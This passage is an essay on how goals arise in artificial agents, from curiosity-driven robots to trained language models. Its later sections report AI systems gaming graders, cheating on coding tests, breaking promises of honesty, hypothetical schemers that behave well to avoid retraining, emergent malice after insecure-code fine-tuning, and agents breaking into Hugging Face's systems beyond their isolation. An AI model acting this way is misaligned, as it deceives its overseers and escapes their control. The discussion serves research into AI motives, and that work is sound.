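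The researchers then kept swapping the labels of two digits, so that images of zeros might be labelled as nines. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better. With 500 swaps in each pass through the images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the other network continued to learn.

Man and colleagues criticise earlier designs for telling a system to keep arbitrary values within a range, but their own program also has a value to improve. They chose accuracy as the test, supplied the labels that determine it, and acknowledge that they specify a target for the network. It also isn't clear that vulnerability helped. A program that tried a higher and a lower rate on recent images might have adapted as well without treating any digit as food. The experiment can't exclude this because it compared the network only with fixed and randomly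 changing rates.

A soft robot whose skin could tear would be a better case, because a tear would damage it whatever its program counted as damage. If an engineer deleted the instruction to protect the skin, the robot would soon stop working. So we have less reason to call the goal merely the engineer's than we do with a thermostat, which works equally well at any setting. But being breakable doesn't by itself give a thing goals, since a wine glass can break too, and the robot would grow or repair its skin as a living thing does only if somebody built it to.

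### Turning rewards into goals

A reward only tells an agent how well it has done. It doesn't describe a state to aim at. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, proposed a way to get from one to the other. They define a goal as a set of equally acceptable states that an agent wants to bring about by its own action, and argue that goals summarise lower-level rewards. They rewrite any reward as

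r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e(c) + e′(a)

Here c is the situation and a is the action. The function h maps the situation to a goal, and f maps the action to an outcome, expressed in the same way as the goal. The closer the outcome is to the goal, the higher the reward. The last two terms cover any part of the reward that depends only on the situation or only on the action.

They tested this with a simulated three-jointed arm. A program rewarded the arm for making the scene in front of it visually striking, and the scene was most striking when the hand and an object were close together. The arm had no instruction to reach for anything, but over a million steps, h came to represent the object's position and f the hand's. A learning procedure that used both brought the hand into contact with the object every time.

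Here a general reward produced a particular goal, which is what the critics of cybernetics asked for. But Rolf and Asada had already supplied the positions of the hand and the object, mixed with irrelevant numbers, and chosen how many dimensions a goal could have. They ask whether the goals are the robot's "own" and leave the question open.

Rolf and Asada's proof that every reward can be rewritten this way has a drawback similar to that of utility functions that fit any behaviour. Suppose c and a are single positive numbers and the reward is 2ca. This equals −(c − a)² + c² + a², so the goal seems to be to make a equal to c. But it also equals −(2c − a/2)² + 4c² + a²/4, which would make the goal 4c. Rolf and Asada choose the first version because its leftover terms are smallest. Yet an agent that maximised 2ca would ignore both goals and make a as large as it could.

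They also applied the method to over 1.6 million visits to Yahoo's front page, with clicks as the reward. It picked news stories that would have attracted an estimated 2.3 times as many clicks as stories chosen at random. The goals it found were probably readers' interests, but Yahoo wanted the clicks, and few people would say the recommendation program wanted anything.

### Agents that choose their own tasks

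Some artificial agents are called autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". *HERAKLES* (2025) describes them as able to generate, select and train on their own goals. Their designers supply a rule for preferring some tasks to others instead of a list of tasks.

One rule is to prefer what is new or surprising. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a machine for going where its model of the world made mistakes. But a machine with this reward may sit in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next pattern.

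Rewarding an agent for learning progress, meaning improvement, avoids this. Suppose a robot's success rate has recently risen from 20 to 45 per cent at stacking blocks and from 97 to 98 per cent at pushing them, and it has never managed to throw one over a wall. It will practise stacking until it stops improving, then switch to another task. It will also stop watching static, because its predictions of static never improve. By 2013 Adrien Baranes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer had robots choosing which movements to practise in roughly this way.

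A third rule is to maximise empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined in 2005 as the most information an agent's actions can carry about what it will sense later. On the five-place track, a robot at either end can reach two places in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Anywhere else it can reach three places, which gives about 1.58 bits. Over two steps, it can reach all five places only from the middle, where its empowerment is about 2.32 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment over two steps will therefore go to the middle, although its rule doesn't specify the middle. If the designer chooses four steps instead, the robot can reach every place from anywhere, so it has no reason to move and therefore no goal.

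### Language models that propose goals

Since at least 2023, researchers have also asked language models to propose the tasks, in the hope that the models have learned from human writing what people find interesting. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), a model looks at the objects in a scene and suggests tasks for a robot to try. A filter that the researchers wrote then favours novel tasks at which the robot would succeed about half the time. Programs that work go into a library of skills for later use.

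In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left out the filter. They gave a coding assistant a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The assistant ran on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 and had no task or score. Thirteen copies each spent 30 hours there. The island reset every hour, but the copies kept their notes.

The agents built towers, bowled the rock at cubes and laid out constellations. One put eight cubes around a structure it called a cathedral, then set out to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Eight agents climbed the island's highest point, while another never got onto a raised platform and spent most of its time making pictures. When Cloos and colleagues later set four tasks, such as building a tall tower against the clock, the experienced agents generally did better than new ones. Deleting an agent's notes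 about a technique made it worse at the task that needed that technique, so the notes were guiding its behaviour rather than merely describing it.

Ruyer's car was not supposed to go for a drive by itself, for fun. These agents come close to doing that, though Cloos and colleagues leave open whether they experience fun. The agents got some outside direction from a file that described them as curious and easily bored, and from a program that prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. Some responded to the prompt with a single full stop and did nothing else. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the file to see how much depended on it, but removing the file doesn't remove what the model has learned from people about bowling and Orion.

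In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) found much less variety. They compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. Nobody earned anything for learning more recipes. People gradually explored and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and 50 runs of the same model looked much alike. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as a student would, helped only a little.

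The two results are compatible, because the models, instructions and surroundings all differed. The potion game's models, including GPT-5, were older than the one on the island, although a check with the later GPT-5.4 led to the same conclusion. Together, the two results suggest that a language model's choice of goals depends heavily on how someone sets it up. The potion game tested only how models choose from a list, since the researchers had invented all six potions.

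### Whether the regress has only moved up

All these designs start from something that people fixed, such as a fitness function, a set point, a rule for being curious or a prompt. One could conclude that the regress of set points has only moved up a level. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) comes close to this conclusion when it holds that an agent's implementation or prompt always constrains its goals, even if the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that agents should eventually propose their own fitness functions and benchmarks, whereas present systems mostly generate subgoals within a task. But an agent would need a standard for choosing between fitness functions, and it couldn't have chosen all its standards in this way.

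A person couldn't choose their own reward first either. Suppose a girl on a beach digs a canal from her sandcastle to the sea. Nobody told her to, and she has no inherited desire for canals. We might explain her goal by a general liking for making things happen, together with the sand, the water and a spade. If that is a good explanation, so is a similar explanation of the simulated arm's reaching. It starts from a reward that isn't defined in terms of reaching, and it shows what would have produced a different goal. Requiring the arm to choose its own reward first would hold it to a stricter standard than the girl.

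However, the general drive must be specific enough to rule some behavior out. Learning progress, for example, predicts that a robot will abandon a task it has mastered, but "the model was curious" would fit a tower, a constellation or a game of bowling equally well. To explain why the agents on the island bowled, we would have to know how training gave the model its tendencies, and we can't learn that from any reward function on the island.

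The comparison with the girl also works only for particular goals. Her general liking came from ancestors nobody designed, while the arm's reward came from researchers who already had goals, so the arm can't show how goals began. For a goal to be an agent's own, failing at it would have to be bad for the agent; it isn't enough that the designer didn't foresee the goal. On Singh and colleagues' grid, an agent that never finds food is "hungry" for all 75,000 steps, but it can still move as well at the end as at the start.

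## Goals that arise in training

The agents that went bowling on the simulated island had no reward function there, so much of what they did must have come from how Anthropic, which makes Claude, had trained the model. Training leaves better records than evolution did. A company can keep the data, the scores and a copy of the model from every stage, and could in principle repeat the process with one thing changed. But knowing what the trainers rewarded isn't enough to identify a model's goals, because a reward can make a model behave in a certain way without determining why it behaves that way.

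### What a reward changes

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the others. In reinforcement learning, a learning rule adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The learning rule uses the score, but the network does not have to receive it as input.

Suppose a designer wants the robot on the five-place track to fetch a coin. The robot starts in the middle and can go left or right. Throughout training the coin is at the right-hand end, and so is a lamp. The robot scores 1 for going right and 0 for going left. It goes right with probability

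P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x + w₂y)))

Here x is 1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and y does the same for the lamp. The parameters w₁ and w₂ determine how strongly the coin and the lamp attract the robot. Under a standard learning rule, each rewarded move to the right raises w₁ by η(1 − P)x and w₂ by η(1 − P)y, where η is a small number that sets the learning speed. Moves to the left score 0 and leave both parameters unchanged. Because x and y are both 1 throughout training, the two parameters always rise by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes.

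Two robots that start with different parameters can therefore go through the same training and come out like this:

| | w₁, w₂ before | w₁, w₂ after | Goes right in training | Goes right if the coin moves left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First robot | 1, −1 | 3, 1 | 98% | 12% |
| Second robot | −1, 1 | 1, 3 | 98% | 88% |

Both robots go right half the time before training and 98 per cent of the time afterwards. When the designer moves the coin to the left and leaves the lamp in place, the first robot usually follows the coin and the second usually goes to the lamp. The designer could not have discovered this difference from the reward function or the scores. Putting the coin and the lamp at opposite ends in some training runs would have removed the difference, but only a designer who had thought of the lamp would do that.

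Lauro Langosco and colleagues found the same thing in a real network in 2022. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skill carries over to new situations but the goal its designers intended doesn't. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites it alongside a program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

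### Learned optimisers

In their 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization", Evan Hubinger and four colleagues had given a theoretical argument for expecting such mismatches. Training is a search for parameters that score well. It might find a network that itself searches, comparing possible actions by how well they serve some objective. That objective would be distinct from the trainers', and the two could match in every situation that came up in training but differ elsewhere.

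Hubinger and his colleagues were most worried about a network that understood it was in training. If its objective differed from the trainers', it might do what they wanted so that they wouldn't change it. High scores would then be no evidence that the network shared their objective. The argument shows this is possible, but not how often it happens. It also concerns networks that contain an objective and search for ways to achieve it, whereas the CoinRun agents may have had only a habit of running right.

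Alex Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" disputed a different assumption, that an agent trained with rewards will want reward. Turner described reward as a chisel that shapes an agent's thinking. The robots above fit this description, since they have parameters for the coin and the lamp but none for the score. A network would learn to pursue reward only if it had some representation of reward and scored well by acting on it. An agent that plays CoinRun has little opportunity to form such a representation. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, tests and how to pass them, so Turner's argument doesn't rule out that it will pursue reward.

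### Patterns of thought that get themselves selected

In December 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a way to predict which motives training would produce. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, explains that the model's basic unit is a cognitive pattern, a way of thinking inside an AI that affects what the AI does. A pattern causes actions, the actions receive scores, and training strengthens the patterns that led to high scores. To predict what will drive the finished AI, we ask which patterns would cause the actions that do most to preserve those patterns' influence until people start using the AI.

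Three kinds of pattern do well by this standard. Fitness-seekers pursue influence after training, or something close to it such as reward, for its own sake. Schemers seek influence to achieve some other long-term goal. Kludges are collections of smaller aims that correlated with high scores, such as making tests pass or flattering the user. Natural selection mostly gave animals kludges. A hungry bird, for example, looks for food rather than trying to have descendants.

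Suppose the model is learning to write software, and a program scores its work by running tests. If cheating on the tests scores best, all three patterns will cheat, but they would behave differently once people were using the model. A schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it, whereas a kludge built around passing tests probably wouldn't pursue an elaborate plan unlike anything in training. People who find a model cheating therefore learn little about what it will do elsewhere unless they know why it cheated.

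But if all three patterns cause the same behaviour in training, they score equally and selection doesn't favour any of them. In the replicator equation, types with equal fitness keep their initial shares, just as training never changed the difference between the robots' two parameters. The behavioural selection model therefore narrows the possible motives to those that score well, but it doesn't explain which of these a trained model ends up with.

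The follow-up describes a larger omission, which is that an AI might change its motives by reflecting on them, and suggests that reflection could be the main cause of AI motives. It also says that culture, rather than selection among our ancestors, explains much of human motivation, and that something similar is likely in AI systems once they can remember more and communicate with one another. If so, even a perfect account of training would become a less reliable guide to a model's motives the longer people used the model.

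### Characters learned from text

Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict how a text continues by training on a vast amount of human writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that most of an AI assistant's motives come from pretraining. They work at Anthropic and describe their proposal as stating an idea that many people had already put forward.

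In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them wants. Pretraining thus teaches the model to represent many characters, or personas. Developers then train it on conversations between a user and an assistant, a stage called post-training. On this account, post-training mainly refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits explain most of what the finished system does. Each training example is evidence of what sort of character would give the answer it contains.

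This would explain a result that surprised many researchers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered a request for code with insecure code and didn't mention the security holes. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes said that AIs should rule over humans. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways too, so the examples made a malicious Assistant more likely. The malicious answers didn't appear when the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. In that case, a helpful assistant would write the same code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the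 school play.

Wang and colleagues, whose 2025 work Marks and colleagues describe, found a pattern of internal activity that was stronger in versions of GPT-4o with this broad malice. Strengthening the pattern made the malicious behaviour more common, and weakening it made the behaviour less common. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters, which suggests that the fine-tuning had brought out something the model already contained.

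The account also predicts that different pretraining text would produce different motives, and Tice and colleagues tested this in 2026. Models pretrained on more descriptions of badly behaved AIs became worse-behaved assistants, and models pretrained on more descriptions of well-behaved AIs became better-behaved ones. This meets one requirement for an explanation of goals, which is to show what would have produced a different result.

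In another of Marks and colleagues' examples, the researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. This doesn't show that Claude wanted to make paperclips, because the researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal and the model had only to fill in a likely one. It does show that the paperclips came from stories about AI takeovers, where they are a stock example, since it is hard to see how anything in post-training would have encouraged them.

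*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that a system can understand a motive without having it, as when it knows what honesty is but doesn't care about it. The paper argues only that learning human concepts early makes a system's motives more likely to be built from them.

Even if the persona account is right, it explains goals in terms of other goals. The model's characters have goals because the people who wrote about them had such goals or knew others who did. The model gets its goals from a society that already had them, much as McCulloch's chess machine acquired the goal of winning from opponents who already knew the game.

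### Whether the character is the whole story

If the Assistant is a character, the goals could belong to the character or to the network that produces it. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an actor with his own goals, who could change how he plays Hamlet to argue for higher pay for actors. At the other, it is more like the laws of physics in a simulated world, which have no goals even though the people in that world do. In between, the network might have a simple mechanism that picks whichever character best serves some goal, such as keeping users engaged, though none of the characters has that goal.

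In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message that promised it one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, and that broke off just before the result. One task was a probability problem, a kind of task the model tends to prefer, and the other was a request for help with a mass poisoning. The model completed the message with the side of the coin that led to the probability problem 88 per cent of the time, and with the other side 1 per cent of the time. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the message, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. Before post-training, the model usually gave the two sides about equal chances.

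The model was predicting the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text in which the Assistant wasn't speaking. This is harder to explain if the network only simulates characters. But it doesn't show that the network has purposes of its own, because post-training might have taught it that texts like this usually lead to tasks the Assistant is willing to do, much as a reader of detective novels expects the murderer to be caught.

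Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. They note that networks that started with random parameters and had no human games to copy have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters. They think a language model is more likely to reuse the characters it has, because that is a simpler way to score well, but that this could change as companies do more reinforcement learning. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that reinforcement learning already does more than choose between characters. Under enough pressure to score well, a model's written reasoning can become hard for people to read, which wouldn't be expected if training only made the model more like one human character and less like another.

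### Models that follow the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its work. A model that follows the grader and one that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what the model believed to tell them apart.

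They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set said the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run without safety training. The table gives how often each version broke the promise:

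| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it read any documents, so most of its change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. In 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed what it took to be the grader's style preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and left the grader out, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run.

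This is better evidence of a motive than a record of behaviour, for the same reason that an experimenter learns more about a mouse by moving the cheese than by watching it run. It also shows the late CoinRun-style mistake in a form that is harder to correct. Trainers can move the coin, but a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will score well wherever they put it. But the experiment doesn't distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues approval for its own sake or only to protect some other goal.

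*RL creates split personas* argues that such a model may not have a single motive. Suppose a model earns a reward for cheating on a long coding task. This pushes it towards cheating in general and towards cheating on similar tasks. Training on other tasks, where cheating earns no reward, cancels the general push but leaves much of the specific one. After enough training, the model adopts the character and beliefs most likely to score well in the current context. It may be scrupulous in conversation and ruthless in a coding test, without either character being a disguise for the other.

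The post offers this as a way of thinking and reports no new experiments. An experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which a commenter on the post quotes, fits it fairly well. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on many real opportunities to cheat. The model did what it believed would score well on the task, even when this was harmful or deceptive. But when nothing in the context suggested a reward or a grader, it seemed well behaved and showed none of the general malice that Betley's team had found.

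Training a model to misbehave in a narrow way changed its character broadly in one experiment but not in the other. Perhaps the results differed because the insecure code suggested a saboteur, while the cheating suggested someone who wants to pass exams. But explaining such results afterwards is easier than predicting them, and the commenter who quotes the report isn't sure what anyone would have predicted beforehand about models and graders from the persona account.

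### Preferences fitted to choices

Another approach is to ask the models what they prefer. In "Utility Engineering" (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as getting a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce the choices. They found that a single set of utilities fitted larger models' choices better, and concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

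In a simple version of the method, a model chooses A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If the model chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, A's utility is 1 higher than B's. If it also chooses B over C 73 per cent of the time, A's utility should be 2 higher than C's, and the model should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. This prediction is testable, unlike the claim that some utility function fits the model's behaviour, which is true of any behaviour if the function can cover whole histories.

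A single choice doesn't show this. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model has to answer with one token, the unit of text it produces at each step, it follows a rule of this form exactly, because that is how such models turn internal scores into probabilities. We could therefore calculate utilities even for a model that was choosing between two labels at random. The utilities are meaningful only if they stay the same when the wording, the labels or the other options change. The paper therefore separates coherence about the economic content of a choice from indifference to features that shouldn't matter. For example, a model might rank investments sensibly and still favour whichever came first in the list.

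Fitted utilities predict new answers of the same kind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted them for seven models in four areas (religions, animals, countries and policies). For choices left out of the fitting, the utilities correctly predicted the model's choice 94 per cent of the time on average, and at least 88 per cent of the time for every model in every area.

But the paper's subtitle refers to "a utility-behavior gap". If a model really wanted an outcome, we would expect it to work harder to bring that outcome about. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to get better work out of models by appealing to their preferences, with no reliable effect. It argues that researchers should study the choices models make between real tasks, because a model that says what it would choose in an imaginary case isn't choosing anything. It also cites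 work that compared models' stated preferences with their actual choices and found only moderate coherence. Economists usually worry that people's purchases don't reveal why they bought things, but much of the data on models doesn't record real choices at all.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests stated preferences more strictly, using seven versions of each of 146 outcomes. The versions differ in the amount of whatever makes the outcome worth choosing. For instance, a model that values saving lives should prefer saving a thousand people to saving a hundred, and saving a hundred to saving ten. A list of utilities could predict most choices between unrelated outcomes and still get this order wrong.

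The fitted utilities therefore describe well how models answer one type of question. They may be part of how a model portrays the Assistant, much as a novelist knows which of two restaurants her detective would prefer. Separate tests are needed to show whether they guide anything else the model does, and the evidence so far suggests they may not.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had asked them to exploit weaknesses in other software and had meant to keep them isolated. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

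That is what the agents did, and METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check whether they had found them in the intended way. Their behaviour would also fit other motives. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed the most obvious one, that they wanted to steal the answers.

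This inference is much better than the first guess. It rests partly on about 1,300 records that include the agents' written reasoning, and it explains why agents that had the answers kept looking. It also depends on knowing that the agents had a false belief about the scorer, because their behaviour makes little sense otherwise. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what it then does, as Højmark and colleagues warn, and METR had to use unreliable AI tools to read most of the records.

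The agents wanted to understand the scorer, but it is unclear why. Each may have wanted a high score on its own task, but some agents ran experiments to help the others that could ruin their own chances. A few of these agents gave up little, because they thought they had already lost any chance of a good score. The other sacrifices may reflect a tendency to help fellow agents, or a habit of joining whatever project is under way. Any of these motives could have led an agent to the same attack.

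METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions such an inquiry would have to answer, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause. So even in one of the most closely studied cases, investigators described in detail what the agents did and plausibly explained why, but did not establish where the motive came from.

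### Goals as models of the world

Richard Ngo, in *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), proposes that an intelligent agent's goals are models of how it wants the world to be, of the same type as its model of how the world is. The studies above instead look for a goal in a score, a character or a list of utilities.

Ngo describes utility functions as global but shallow. They give a number to every possible state of the world, usually based on a few simple features, such as how much people consume. A goal-model is local but deep. An architect with a cathedral in mind knows how the spire should relate to the nave, but she may not know whether she would prefer a 60 per cent chance of one imperfect cathedral to a 40 per cent chance of another. She works by noticing where the building differs from what she has in mind and changing the building to match. This is feedback control again, but with a detailed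 picture in place of the set point.

A commenter gives the example of a program trained to predict what happens in recorded video games. If researchers tell the program that the player goes on to win, then carry out the moves it predicts, it plays fairly well, although it has no utility function and never receives a reward. Its characteristic mistakes come from choosing the move a winning player would probably have made, which isn't always the move most likely to win.

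If language models' goals are of this kind, that might explain why their forced choices predict so little else. A model could represent a well-written program in detail and steer towards it, but have no settled view about kayaks and poverty until someone demands an answer. The proposal could also account for characters, since a character could be a model of how a particular kind of person would act. This is only a suggestion, and Ngo calls the idea inchoate because he doesn't know what a model of the world is.

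Ngo's account of what a goal is doesn't by itself explain why an agent has one goal-model and not another. He suggests that people choose goals that fit their idea of themselves, such as being a good person or a success, and that keeping this identity intact is a kind of control. When a commenter asked where identities come from, the reply was that new ones fit earlier ones, and that the earliest depend on what the brain's chemistry once rewarded. This explanation leads back to the drives that evolution supplied in people, and to training in a language model.

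### From a causal history to an owner

Training gives a causal history of a model's goals, and parts of that history help explain them. Betley's team changed a model's character by changing a few thousand examples, and Tice's team did it by changing the text the models were trained on. These experiments show which way a change will push a model, but they don't let anyone predict from a reward function and a collection of text what the finished model will pursue in a situation that training never covered. The robot with two parameters was easy to predict because we could see that one was for the coin and the other for the lamp. A language model has billions of parameters, and hardly any of them have a meaning that anyone can state.

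Behavioural tests alone are unlikely to close this gap. *From personas to intentions* warns that training may improve a model's results on safety tests without changing its motives, and argues that a description of the model's usual character can't distinguish between motives that would lead to different behaviour only in rare circumstances. Changing a model's beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did, is more informative, but researchers have to know which beliefs to change.

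It is also unclear whose goals these are. Nobody who trained the CoinRun agent wanted it to ignore the coin, so its goal of running to the end of the level didn't come from them. But as with the marble in its bowl, that doesn't make the goal the agent's own. On the self-maintenance view, a goal is a system's own only if failure is bad for the system. Training seems to offer something similar, because a pattern of thought that leads to low scores loses influence, much as an organism that can't find food wastes away.

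But the pattern does nothing to rebuild itself. The trainers' learning rule strengthens or weakens it, and once they stop training and fix the parameters, the pattern stays the same no matter how many failures follow. A schemer that behaved well to keep its trainers from altering it would be a closer parallel, since it would be acting to preserve itself. But it would be protecting a goal it already had, so the threat of alteration couldn't have given it that goal.

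To settle the matter, we would also have to say what the goal belongs to, which might be the network, the Assistant it portrays, or a character that appears only in coding tests. With an organism, we can usually identify the owner by its body, because the same animal gets hungry and frightened, and can die if it fails to eat or to escape. The characters in a language model share one set of parameters, but one character's failure does not harm the others.
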